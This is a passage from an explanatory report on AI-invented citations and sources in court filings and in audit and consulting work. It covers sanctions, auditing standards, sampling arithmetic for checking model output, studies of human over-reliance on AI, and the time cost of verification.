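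A rule that requires filers to check that their authorities exist is easier to defend than one that requires them to disclose whether anyone used AI. The local lawyers in *Withers* could not have made an accurate disclosure, because their colleagues hadn't told them about the AI use, but they could have checked the authorities by looking up six cases. A verification rule also catches errors from a careless colleague or an old template, and it doesn't discourage lawyers from using AI responsibly. It formally adds little to Rule 11, but it specifies exactly what filers must check, which may help people without lawyers most. So far there is no good evidence that either kind of rule reduces errors.

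### Do sanctions deter?

After *Mata*, Willison expected the publicity to deter other lawyers from citing invented authorities. Two years later he called that assumption naive because the database had gained 20 cases in May 2025, with almost a week of the month left.

The total could be growing even if sanctions deter some lawyers, because far more lawyers use AI than in 2023 and judges now look for invented cases. Models also invent fewer citations than they did then, which would tend to lower the total. A fair test of sanctions would compare how often lawyers make the error under heavier and lighter penalties, but the database can't provide those rates.

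Individual cases give some reason for doubt. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, one of them in four within 30 days. Some may have filed the later documents before any court had punished them for the earlier ones. Withers's lawyer has no such excuse, because she had already faced Aycock at a hearing, though she had not yet been fined. In *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group who replaced a brief containing invented cases with a corrected version that contained more of them.

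A penalty can deter only people who know they are taking a risk. Schwartz said he never imagined that ChatGPT could make up a case. By 2026 the Fifth Circuit no longer accepted ignorance as an excuse, which seems reasonable for lawyers after three years of publicity. It is much less reasonable for people who can't afford a lawyer, may never have heard of *Mata* and rely on a free chatbot. Larger fines for lawyers won't warn these people, who account for about 60% of the American entries.

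## Auditing: invented sources in firms' reports, and model output as audit evidence

In an audit, an independent accounting firm gathers evidence about the figures in a company's financial statements and signs an opinion on them. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they can't inspect the company's books themselves. Most of the evidence behind the opinion stays in the accounting firm's own files, so an invented source could go unnoticed there for much longer than in a legal filing, where the other side can check the citations.

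The opinion doesn't guarantee that every figure is right. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards that many countries use. On fraud, its *ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the auditor's aim as reasonable assurance that the statements as a whole contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of people who use the statements. For a company with a profit of £20 million, auditors might set the threshold at £1 million. A £3,000 mistake in travel expenses would then be too small to matter, unless it was a sign of fraud.

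Audit evidence is the information auditors use to reach their conclusions. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Under the PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources*, auditors need evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Quality depends on relevance and reliability. A letter that a bank sends directly to the auditor is more reliable evidence of a cash balance than a spreadsheet from the company's finance department. But the letter is hardly relevant to whether the company's inventory is worth the amount stated in its accounts.

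Auditors record their work in work papers so that another auditor can follow what they did and why they reached their conclusions. They must also apply professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and testing explanations even when they sound plausible. Language models make this harder because their false statements usually sound plausible.

### Invented sources at the four largest firms

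The four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, have all published reports with errors that look AI-generated. The most serious case is a 237-page report by Deloitte Australia on the computer systems that automatically penalize people on welfare. Australia's employment department published the report in July 2025 and, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), paid A$440,000 (US$290,000) for it.

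Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in the report. He first noticed a book attributed to a law professor but outside her field. The report also cited academic papers that didn't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a Federal Court judge. Rudge considered the false quotation more serious than the invented papers because it misstated the law to a government in what was "effectively an audit" of its legal compliance.

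Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department posted a corrected version on 3 October 2025, which disclosed the use of an AI system, Azure OpenAI. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Deloitte wrote in the new version that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true if other evidence supported them. But if a firm can delete sources without changing any conclusion, the conclusions never depended on those sources, and readers who thought they did were misled about the evidence.

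A second Deloitte report, on health care in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, cost nearly $1.6 million and ran to 526 pages. The provincial government released it in May 2025. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) says a local news outlet found that the report's cost-effectiveness analysis used made-up papers. Some of the papers listed as co-authors real researchers who said they had never worked together. Deloitte Canada replied that it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations" and that correcting them would not affect the findings. Invented papers in a cost analysis are harder to dismiss than a faulty footnote, since the figures may depend on them.

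In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, had found similar errors in four PwC publications from the Middle East. The papers covered subjects such as AI agents and electric vehicles and were meant to help PwC's partners win consulting work, according to *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors* (Umesh, 2026). EY and KPMG had already withdrawn reports after GPTZero investigations.

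One PwC paper reported that 70% of chief executives in the Middle East thought generative AI would transform their companies, and credited the figure to a PwC survey. But the news article cited in the footnote does not mention that survey (Constantin, 2026, *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*). The web address in another footnote contained a "chatgpt.com" tag, which suggests that someone found the page through ChatGPT but doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote the text. Citing an article that doesn't mention the survey is stronger evidence of careless work, whatever tool the writers used.

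| Report | Kind of work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | Assurance review for a government department | Corrected version and partial refund |
| Deloitte Canada, 2025 | Consulting for a provincial government | Deloitte promised corrections |
| EY and KPMG | The firms' own publications | Both firms withdrew their reports |
| PwC Middle East, 2026 | Marketing | The *Financial Times* confirmed the errors |

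None of these documents was an audit opinion on a company's financial statements, and the news coverage of them doesn't report any signed opinion that contained or relied on similar errors. This is only weak evidence that audits are free of such errors, because outsiders can't check audit work papers the way Rudge and GPTZero could check the footnotes in these public reports.

### How a false statement gets into an audit

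Audit firms first used generative AI mainly for paperwork. Some firms the PCAOB questioned let staff use it for administrative documents and first drafts of memos, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI*. Firms have since begun using the tools for work closer to the audit evidence. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, lists current and potential uses, including matching documents to sampled transactions, summarizing minutes, translating documents and classifying contracts.

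A misread contract can lead to a wrong figure. Suppose a software company signs a two-year support contract for £240,000 on 1 December, and its financial year ends on 31 December. By then it has provided one month of support, so it should record £10,000 of revenue. If a model describes the contract as a one-off sale, the auditor may accept the whole £240,000, which overstates revenue by £230,000.

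Errors in summaries of board minutes affect an audit less directly. Auditors read minutes early to decide where the risks lie. If the board discussed a customer's lawsuit and the summary leaves it out, the auditor may never ask whether the company should have set money aside for it. The audit plan then has a gap even though nothing in the summary is false. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) therefore treats omissions and distortions as separate risks from hallucinations.

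A model can also misquote an accounting standard. Standards have numbered paragraphs, so a model can cite a plausible paragraph number for a rule the standard doesn't contain, as it does with page numbers in court opinions. It may also accurately quote an outdated version. An auditor who relies on either kind of quotation could approve the wrong accounting treatment for every transaction the rule covers.

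The most troubling error is a work paper that describes work nobody did. For example, work papers on cash often state that the auditor compared the balance with the bank's letter. A model drafting one is likely to include that sentence because similar work papers do, even if the letter never arrived. A reviewer would discover the error only by asking to see the letter.

Agents, which carry out several steps on their own, create more opportunities for error. The FRC warns that the model coordinating the steps may invent a conclusion and attribute it to another part of the system. Small error rates can also compound across steps. If each of ten steps has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 82%.

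An auditor can misinterpret even a correct output. In one FRC example, a tool checks whether contracts contain leases and summarizes the relevant parts. An auditor who mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contract may miss a clause that obliges the company to pay for something else.

Companies also use AI to prepare their accounts, so an auditor may receive invented material from the client. The American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for US accountants, published a practice aid on both uses in October 2026. It advises auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, including indirectly through other departments, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). For example, a client's valuation memo could cite a market study that doesn't exist, so the auditor would need to look up the study as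 well as check the memo's arithmetic.

In published tests, the fine-tuned Qwen model that looked for errors in financial documents had an F1 score of 54%. A tool that found 54 of 100 errors and also raised 46 false alarms would get the same score. The small Mistral model tuned on financial writing invented amounts of money in nearly all its summaries of texts that contained none. Neither result is a good estimate of how well the tools that large firms now use would perform, but both are reasons for a firm to test its own tool on its own documents.

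The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), published in June 2025, examined how firms approve automated tools. The six largest UK firms had no formal way of measuring how these tools affected audit quality, according to caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025). This finding covers automated tools of all kinds, and firms may have started measuring since then. DataSnipper, a company that sells audit software, reports that the FRC planned to review the use of generative AI at eight large firms later in 2026.

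### How many contracts should an auditor check?

Checking a small sample of a model's answers can easily miss a fairly common error. Suppose a model extracts the payment terms from 2,000 contracts, and the auditor intends to use its answers as evidence. The model misreads 1.5% of the contracts, or 30 of them. The auditor picks 60 contracts at random and compares the model's answers with the originals. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Each comparison has a 98.5% chance of showing no error, so the chance that all 60 look right is about

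0.985⁶⁰ = 0.40

The auditor would therefore find no errors 40% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs 199 checks, because 0.985¹⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This formula assumes the auditor could pick the same contract more than once. If the auditor never checks a contract twice, the exact number for 2,000 contracts is 189.

| Contracts misread | Chance that 60 checks find no error | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one (formula) | Checks needed (exact) |
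|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.5%) | 74% | 598 | 517 |
| 30 (1.5%) | 40% | 199 | 189 |
| 100 (5%) | 5% | 59 | 58 |

If the auditor finds no errors in 60 checks, they can be about 95% confident that the model misread fewer than 100 contracts. Had it misread 100, they would almost certainly have found at least one. Whether that is good enough depends on how much each misreading overstates revenue. At £1,000 each, even 100 misreadings add up to only £100,000, well below a threshold of £1 million. At £50,000 each, 30 misreadings come to £1.5 million, and the auditor has a 40% chance of missing them all.

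An auditor can do better by sampling the contracts the model is most likely to misread. Suppose all 30 misread contracts are among 200 that the parties later amended, because the model read the original terms and ignored the amendments. If the auditor picks 20 of the amended contracts at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 97%. The auditor should also check the largest contracts individually, since misreading even one could be material.

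One error in a sample of 60 contracts suggests about 33 in the full set, and the auditor needs to find out what caused it. Opening the contracts is a much better check than asking the same model to read them again, because models often repeat their errors. The FRC suggests having a second model, preferably different from the first, review the first one's work.

### What the rules require

Regulators have mostly applied existing audit rules to AI, much as American judges have applied Rule 11. *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*, from California's society of accountants (CalCPA), notes that older standards still largely govern these tools. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that "the human auditor is always accountable". The law firm DAC Beachcroft thinks liability for errors is unlikely to move from auditors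 to technology providers, though no court has yet tested this.

In the United States, the main rule on audit evidence is the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which has a section on evidence that is inconsistent or of doubtful reliability. The board amended the standard in 2024 to cover electronic information and data analysis. A new paragraph covers electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to the auditor, such as a customer's order. According to the PCAOB (2025), auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company received, maintained and processed it, and carry out tests. This requirement applies to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025.

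The amendments also require an audit procedure used for several purposes to achieve each of them, according to the Federal Register's (2024) summary. An AI tool that reads every contract might help the auditor identify risky contracts and gather evidence about revenue. Its output may be reliable enough for choosing which contracts to examine, but not for use as evidence of what they contain.

The PCAOB has not written a standard specifically for generative AI. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said that the regulator had fallen behind and that firms needed clear guidance on testing models and documenting their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the board planned a research project on whether the growing use of technology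 calls for action. The board's amended quality control standard for firms takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

International rules are changing too. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three standards, including ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence. The draft redefines audit evidence and sets stricter requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) targets late 2027 for the final versions.

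The IAASB chose general principles over rules for particular technologies so that its standards would not go out of date as quickly, but this leaves firms to work out the details themselves. The board held discussions with 243 auditors, regulators and others. Its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) reports that participants found the existing quality standards sound but wanted more practical clarity. The board is now publishing four guides on AI tools, which add no new requirements. The first is available, and the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* gives 2027 dates for the others.

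### The FRC's worked examples

The FRC has published the most detailed advice, and its two examples from March 2026 show how the amount of human checking can vary with the task. In one, a model summarizes board minutes. The software splits the minutes into numbered passages, and the model must cite a passage for everything in the summary. The model summarizes each meeting separately, looks for themes across the year and combines the results. The imaginary firm in the example still requires the auditor to read the minutes. It considered dropping this step but wasn't confident that current models would be consistent enough.

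According to the guidance, a model is less likely to invent information if it has to cite a source for everything. The guidance gives no figures to support this, and the American court cases include real citations attached to false quotations. Numbered passages are still useful, because a program can check that each cited passage exists, and the auditor can go straight to it.

In the other example, a tool selects contracts for auditors to test. A model looks for signs of risk, such as refund rights and unusually long terms, and the software gives each contract a score. Auditors then test every contract above a set score. They don't review the tool's assessment of each contract, so the firm relies much more on testing the tool beforehand with contracts from different industries. This is reasonable because the auditors examine the selected contracts themselves. But the tool could still give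 a risky contract a low score, in which case nobody would read it.

The FRC also warns that if a firm fine-tunes a model, it may no longer be able to rely on the developer's tests of the original. It suggests that better prompts or access to tools will often be preferable to fine-tuning.

Auditors must document their use of AI, but under the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), a firm can keep information about a tool's development and testing in one central place rather than in each audit file. The audit file should record what the tool did, which version the team used, what data or prompts they entered and why the tool was suitable. The FRC accepts that auditors may need to document less about a research tool if they check all of its output against the cited sources. The evidence then comes from the sources, which the model only helped to find.

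### Independence

Auditors have to be independent of the companies they audit, and AI tools can put this at risk by producing information that a company would like to have. On 16 November 2026 the FRC published guidance on sharing such information. As Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, explains, the guidance adds no requirements to the existing ethical rules but identifies four threats:

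- **Management.** An auditor's suggestions may amount to helping to run the company.
- **Self-review.** An auditor may end up checking figures or advice that came from the audit firm.
- **Self-interest.** A firm may use the audit to show off its technology and win other work.
- **Familiarity.** An auditor who regularly offers advice on unrelated subjects may seem too close to management.

Self-review is the threat most closely connected with hallucination. Suppose an auditor's tool wrongly reports that a company has understated its stock by £2 million, and the company changes its accounts to match. The next year, the auditor has to judge a figure that came from the audit firm's own error. Auditors may be slower to question such a figure than one from the client's staff.

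Under the guidance, telling a company's board about a weakness in its controls doesn't threaten an auditor's independence when a standard requires it, even if a tool found the weakness. Hodge (2026) reports in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* that the FRC also warned firms not to exaggerate what their AI can do in order to sell more services.

### Reading everything instead of a sample

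The strongest argument for AI in auditing is that people can't read everything. Suppose 20 of a company's 2,000 contracts contain an undisclosed right to a refund. If an auditor reads 60 contracts chosen at random, the chance of seeing even one of the 20 is about 46%. Now suppose a model reads all 2,000, finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The auditor has to read 58 flagged contracts, slightly fewer than before, and finds 18 refund rights. (These figures are invented too.)

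A tool can also find patterns that simple rules miss. The FRC's 2025 guidance describes an imaginary audit of a retailer, in which software looks for unusual journals, the individual entries in a company's accounting records. The software flags some because their amounts are unusual for their descriptions. The auditors ask why and find that the amounts are correct. They then realize that the other journals with the same description may be the suspicious ones, and discover that someone had recorded the wrong description, although the transactions were genuine.

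Such software looks for entries that differ from the rest, so it may miss a false entry that someone makes the same way every month. The imaginary firm in the same example therefore also runs fixed rules that flag suspicious combinations of accounts.

The PCAOB's technology working group argued in a 2024 report that the board should encourage AI by issuing guidance and testing new tools, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025). Hood (2026) reports in *PCAOB's Logothetis* that the board's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job.

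A model can read every contract, but the FRC points out that a tool that covers everything may provide weaker evidence about each item than traditional testing does. An auditor can also use a random sample to estimate the error rate in the remaining contracts, but can't do this with the flagged contracts. If the auditor reads only the 58 flagged contracts, the only evidence that the other 1,942 are clean is that the model didn't flag them.

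Auditing standards haven't settled how much evidence a low risk score provides when software scores every transaction. MindBridge, which sells such software and so benefits from clearer rules, argues that the PCAOB's 2024 amendments don't answer this question. An auditor who treats a low score as proof that an item is correct relies entirely on the model's ability to detect problems, which the firm may never have measured.

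The FRC accepts a higher risk of faulty output if the new procedure is still less likely overall than the alternatives to miss a material misstatement. In the refund example, the model misses two contracts, but an auditor working from a random sample of 60 would, more often than not, miss at least 19 of the 20. The comparison depends on the 90% detection rate. If the refund rights used wording that the model didn't recognize, it could miss all 20, and the auditor would be worse off than with the random sample.

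An auditor can guard against this by combining the two methods and reading the flagged contracts, the largest ones and a random sample of the rest. This takes more reading than either method alone, so it uses up some of the time saved. A firm has little basis for reducing the random sample until it has measured how often its tool misses things.

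## Whether people catch the errors, and what checking costs

Courts and audit regulators both expect a person to catch a model's errors before anyone relies on them, but in experiments people accept many wrong answers, especially when a citation seems to support them. Although careful review could in theory remove most of the risk, thorough checking can use up much of the time the model saved.

### The arithmetic of review

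Suppose a model drafts a brief with 30 citations and has a 1% chance of inventing each one. The chance that the brief contains at least one invented case is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If a reviewer catches nine in ten invented cases, each citation has a 0.1% chance of being invented and missed, and the chance that at least one invented case remains in the brief drops to 3%.

A newer model might invent only one citation in 1,000. The reviewer would then come across an invented case about once in 33 briefs instead of once in three or four, and might start to skim:

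| Citations invented | Share the reviewer catches | Briefs that still contain an invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 26% |
| 1% | 90% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | None | 3.0% |

If the reviewer stops looking altogether, the better model is no safer than the old model with a careful reviewer.

These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the reviewer's misses are too. In practice, invented cases often come in groups, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. If they always came in groups of six, a 1% rate would affect only 5% of briefs, and a reviewer who looked up every case would almost never miss all six. Misses also come in groups. A reviewer who checks nine briefs thoroughly and files the tenth unread catches about nine errors in ten overall, but misses every error in the tenth brief.

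Attention falls when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets as the targets became rarer. In one experiment, targets appeared in 10% of cases, and participants missed more than half of the targets. Pooling several people's answers raised the miss rate further. For example, if three reviewers each independently miss 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 65%. If the firm instead investigates whenever at least one reviewer objects, it misses 22%.

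Seeing an error makes people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden fault. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a firm could keep reviewers alert by regularly planting false citations in drafts. The firm would also learn what share of these its reviewers catch, though it would have to remove any they missed.

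Whether people catch errors also depends on how they check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes people who supervised a coding agent and felt confident but missed hidden faults, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. For a lawyer, rereading a brief to see whether it makes sense is a generic check, while opening the cited case can expose an error.

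### Following wrong advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, studies what they call cognitive surrender, in which people accept an AI's answer instead of reasoning for themselves. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), participants solved problems that test whether people question their first intuition. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

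In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted a chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when their answers were wrong.

Incentives and feedback helped, but only partly. In another experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and could see immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the rate at which people rejected wrong advice rose from 20% to 42%. A lawyer has much more at stake, but may not learn for weeks, or ever, that a citation was false.

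These participants weren't experts answering questions in their own field. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on questions about skin disease. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI tool's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

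The sources helped when the tool was right and did harm when it was wrong. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the tool's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. Some of this gap may be because the questions with misleading sources were harder. The result is still worrying for lawyers, because a real case cited for the wrong rule can look just as convincing as these sources.

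### Awareness isn't enough

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, but this could mean very little checking. In a McKinsey survey cited in Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, only 27% of respondents at organizations using generative AI said that employees review all of its output before use.

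People who have seen fake case citations report more checking. In a survey of 380 students for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had seen fake citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. Experience may have made the first group more careful, but people who check more will also find more fakes.

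Training doesn't solve the problem either. Armin Alimardani, who teaches law at the University of Wollongong in Australia, trained students to check AI output, then examined the assignments of the 28 out of 72 who agreed to take part. His LSJ article, *The siren's song of GenAI*, reports that wholly invented sources were rare but that real sources often didn't support the students' claims. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars in urban areas. In the source, that figure applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

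Alimardani suggests that students started out cautious but gradually came to trust the polished text, a change he calls "verification drift". The assignments show the errors but can't confirm that explanation. He overlooked several of the errors himself until he spent hours on each assignment comparing every claim with its source.

### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomized trial of AI assistance in legal analysis, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

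*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that compared two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before answering. The 127 students completed six tasks, such as a client email and a legal memo. Each student did two tasks without AI and two with each tool, in a random arrangement (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025).

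LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the gains in speed and quality, and the company that makes Vincent quotes the study's hallucination counts in vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025):

| Tool | Time saved, in five of the six tasks | Quality gain, in four of the six tasks | Hallucinations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 |
| Vincent AI | 14–37% | 8–15% | 3 |
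| o1-preview | 12–28% | 10–28% | 11 |

If every student finished, each row covers 254 pieces of work, so even o1-preview's 11 hallucinations amount to about one per 23 pieces. Vincent produced one fewer hallucination than students working alone, which vLex advertises, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The quality gains came mainly from clearer and better organized writing, and the evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. A supervisor who judges a draft by how well it reads could therefore trust it too much.

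Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that in a 2026 trial with about 100 law students, AI use improved performance by nearly 60%, and using it early in a project didn't reduce students' later understanding of the law. But TaxProf Blog notes that AI tended to improve weak first drafts and make the best ones worse.

### Auditors can trust too little

Research on auditors has also found harm from distrusting AI. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on how auditors use specialists' advice that is based partly on AI. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers argue that some experienced auditors discount such advice because it seems to rank digital expertise above their own. The advice in the experiments was good, and auditors who discounted it were more willing to accept aggressive estimates from a company's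 management.

Experience can also make AI more useful. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes a study in which novice auditors with generative AI found more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it, and experienced auditors with AI did best. CFO Dive reports that MIT and Stanford researchers who conducted a field study of accountants warned that less experienced staff may rely on AI even when its stated confidence is low.

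These results concern how auditors use advice and spot risks. They don't show what share of a model's invented statements an auditor would catch, so a firm would have to measure that itself.

### Why lawyers didn't check

In September 2025, 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected explanations that American lawyers had given to courts. Some blamed a lack of time. A lawyer in Indiana had three days to file a brief, asked a paralegal to draft it and didn't review it carefully. Others trusted a legal research product. A lawyer in Washington, DC, had used Lexis for a year without noticing a problem and ignored its warning to check citations. A Louisiana lawyer said she had checked her citations with Westlaw Precision, which she believed was reliable, when she should have used Westlaw's ordinary database.

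Most often, the lawyers blamed the people who worked for them. In Florida, a lawyer with no appellate experience hired a freelance paralegal, then filed the draft without reviewing the authorities it cited. In Hawaii, a lawyer trusted a colleague hired by the day. The lawyers made these excuses while facing punishment, so they may have left out less flattering reasons. But their accounts fit the pattern in *Mata* and *Withers*, where one lawyer signed what another had written.

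People can be less careful when they divide work, even without such pressure. *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance* found that accounting students in an experiment did significantly worse when they shared work with a colleague than when they shared it with technology.

After a law clerk used AI without telling him, one lawyer in Texas now requires staff who help draft a document to give him a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage marked. Staff can't print an invented case from a reliable database, and they have to find the passage in order to mark it.

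### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers gain little from generative AI because the more efficient it makes them, the more they have to check. Austin (2026), in a post also titled *The Verification-Value Paradox*, quotes the argument as a formula:

net value = efficiency gains − verification costs

Yuvaraj calls the argument a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that he has no measurements of lawyers' time and that lawyers already check everything, including junior colleagues' work. A reader replied that searching for an invented case can take a long time because there is nothing to find.

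Whether checking cancels the time saved depends on what the lawyer would have done without the model. Suppose a model's draft with 30 citations saves five hours before any checking. Looking up the cases at 30 seconds each takes 15 minutes, and reading them at 15 minutes each takes seven and a half hours. If the lawyer would have read them anyway, checking adds only the 15 minutes. If she would instead have used cases she already knew well, checking adds both the lookups and the reading, and the work takes two and three-quarter hours longer than it would have without the model.

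Bad citations reduce the gain further. If each one takes 45 minutes to read, reject and replace, six of them would leave the first lawyer with a saving of just 15 minutes, and a seventh would turn it into a loss. (All these times are invented.)

In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, students saved time on most tasks, which counts against Yuvaraj's claim that the net value is often negligible. But their finished work still contained hallucinations, so checking it fully would have taken more time. Alimardani spent hours checking, which supports Yuvaraj, but he was tracing claims in other people's work. A writer who opens each source while writing needs less time.

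Citation-checking software makes invented cases easier to find, but a lawyer still has to read a real case to see whether it supports the point. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* notes that Yuvaraj doesn't expect automation to remove the burden of checking, since an automated checker can be wrong too.

A tool's accuracy alone doesn't show how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

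### Comparing tasks

The case for using a model is strongest when checking is cheap or an undetected error does little harm:

| Task | What a proper check takes | What an undetected error could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Listing possible arguments for a lawyer to research | Almost nothing extra | Little, because the lawyer researches any argument she uses |
| Citing a case in a brief: does it exist? | Seconds | A fine or a struck-out brief |
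| Citing a case in a brief: does it support the point? | Reading the relevant parts of the opinion | A lost argument, and possibly a penalty |
| Sorting small travel claims in an audit | Checking a sample | Usually too little to matter |
| Stating that a cash balance matches the bank's letter | Opening the letter | A material misstatement |
| Summarizing a year's board minutes | Reading all the minutes | A major risk that nobody investigates |

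In the legal example, a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends $2.50 of her time on a 30-second search for a citation. If 1% of citations are invented and each would lead to a $3,000 penalty, the median in Vaquill's count, skipping the search costs an average of $30 per citation. Reading an opinion for 15 minutes costs $75, which avoided penalties would cover only if more than 2.5% of citations are misrepresented and courts penalize every one. This calculation leaves out the harm to the client, and Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry whether or not it saves money.

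The bank letter is easy for an auditor to check. Opening it takes perhaps two minutes, even if the balance is £6 million. The meeting minutes are much harder to check, because the auditor can't tell from a summary what it omits. If the minutes run to 300 pages and each page takes two minutes to read, a full check takes ten hours, as long as reading them without the model. Yuvaraj's argument holds here, and the summary can help the auditor see themes across meetings but can't replace the reading.
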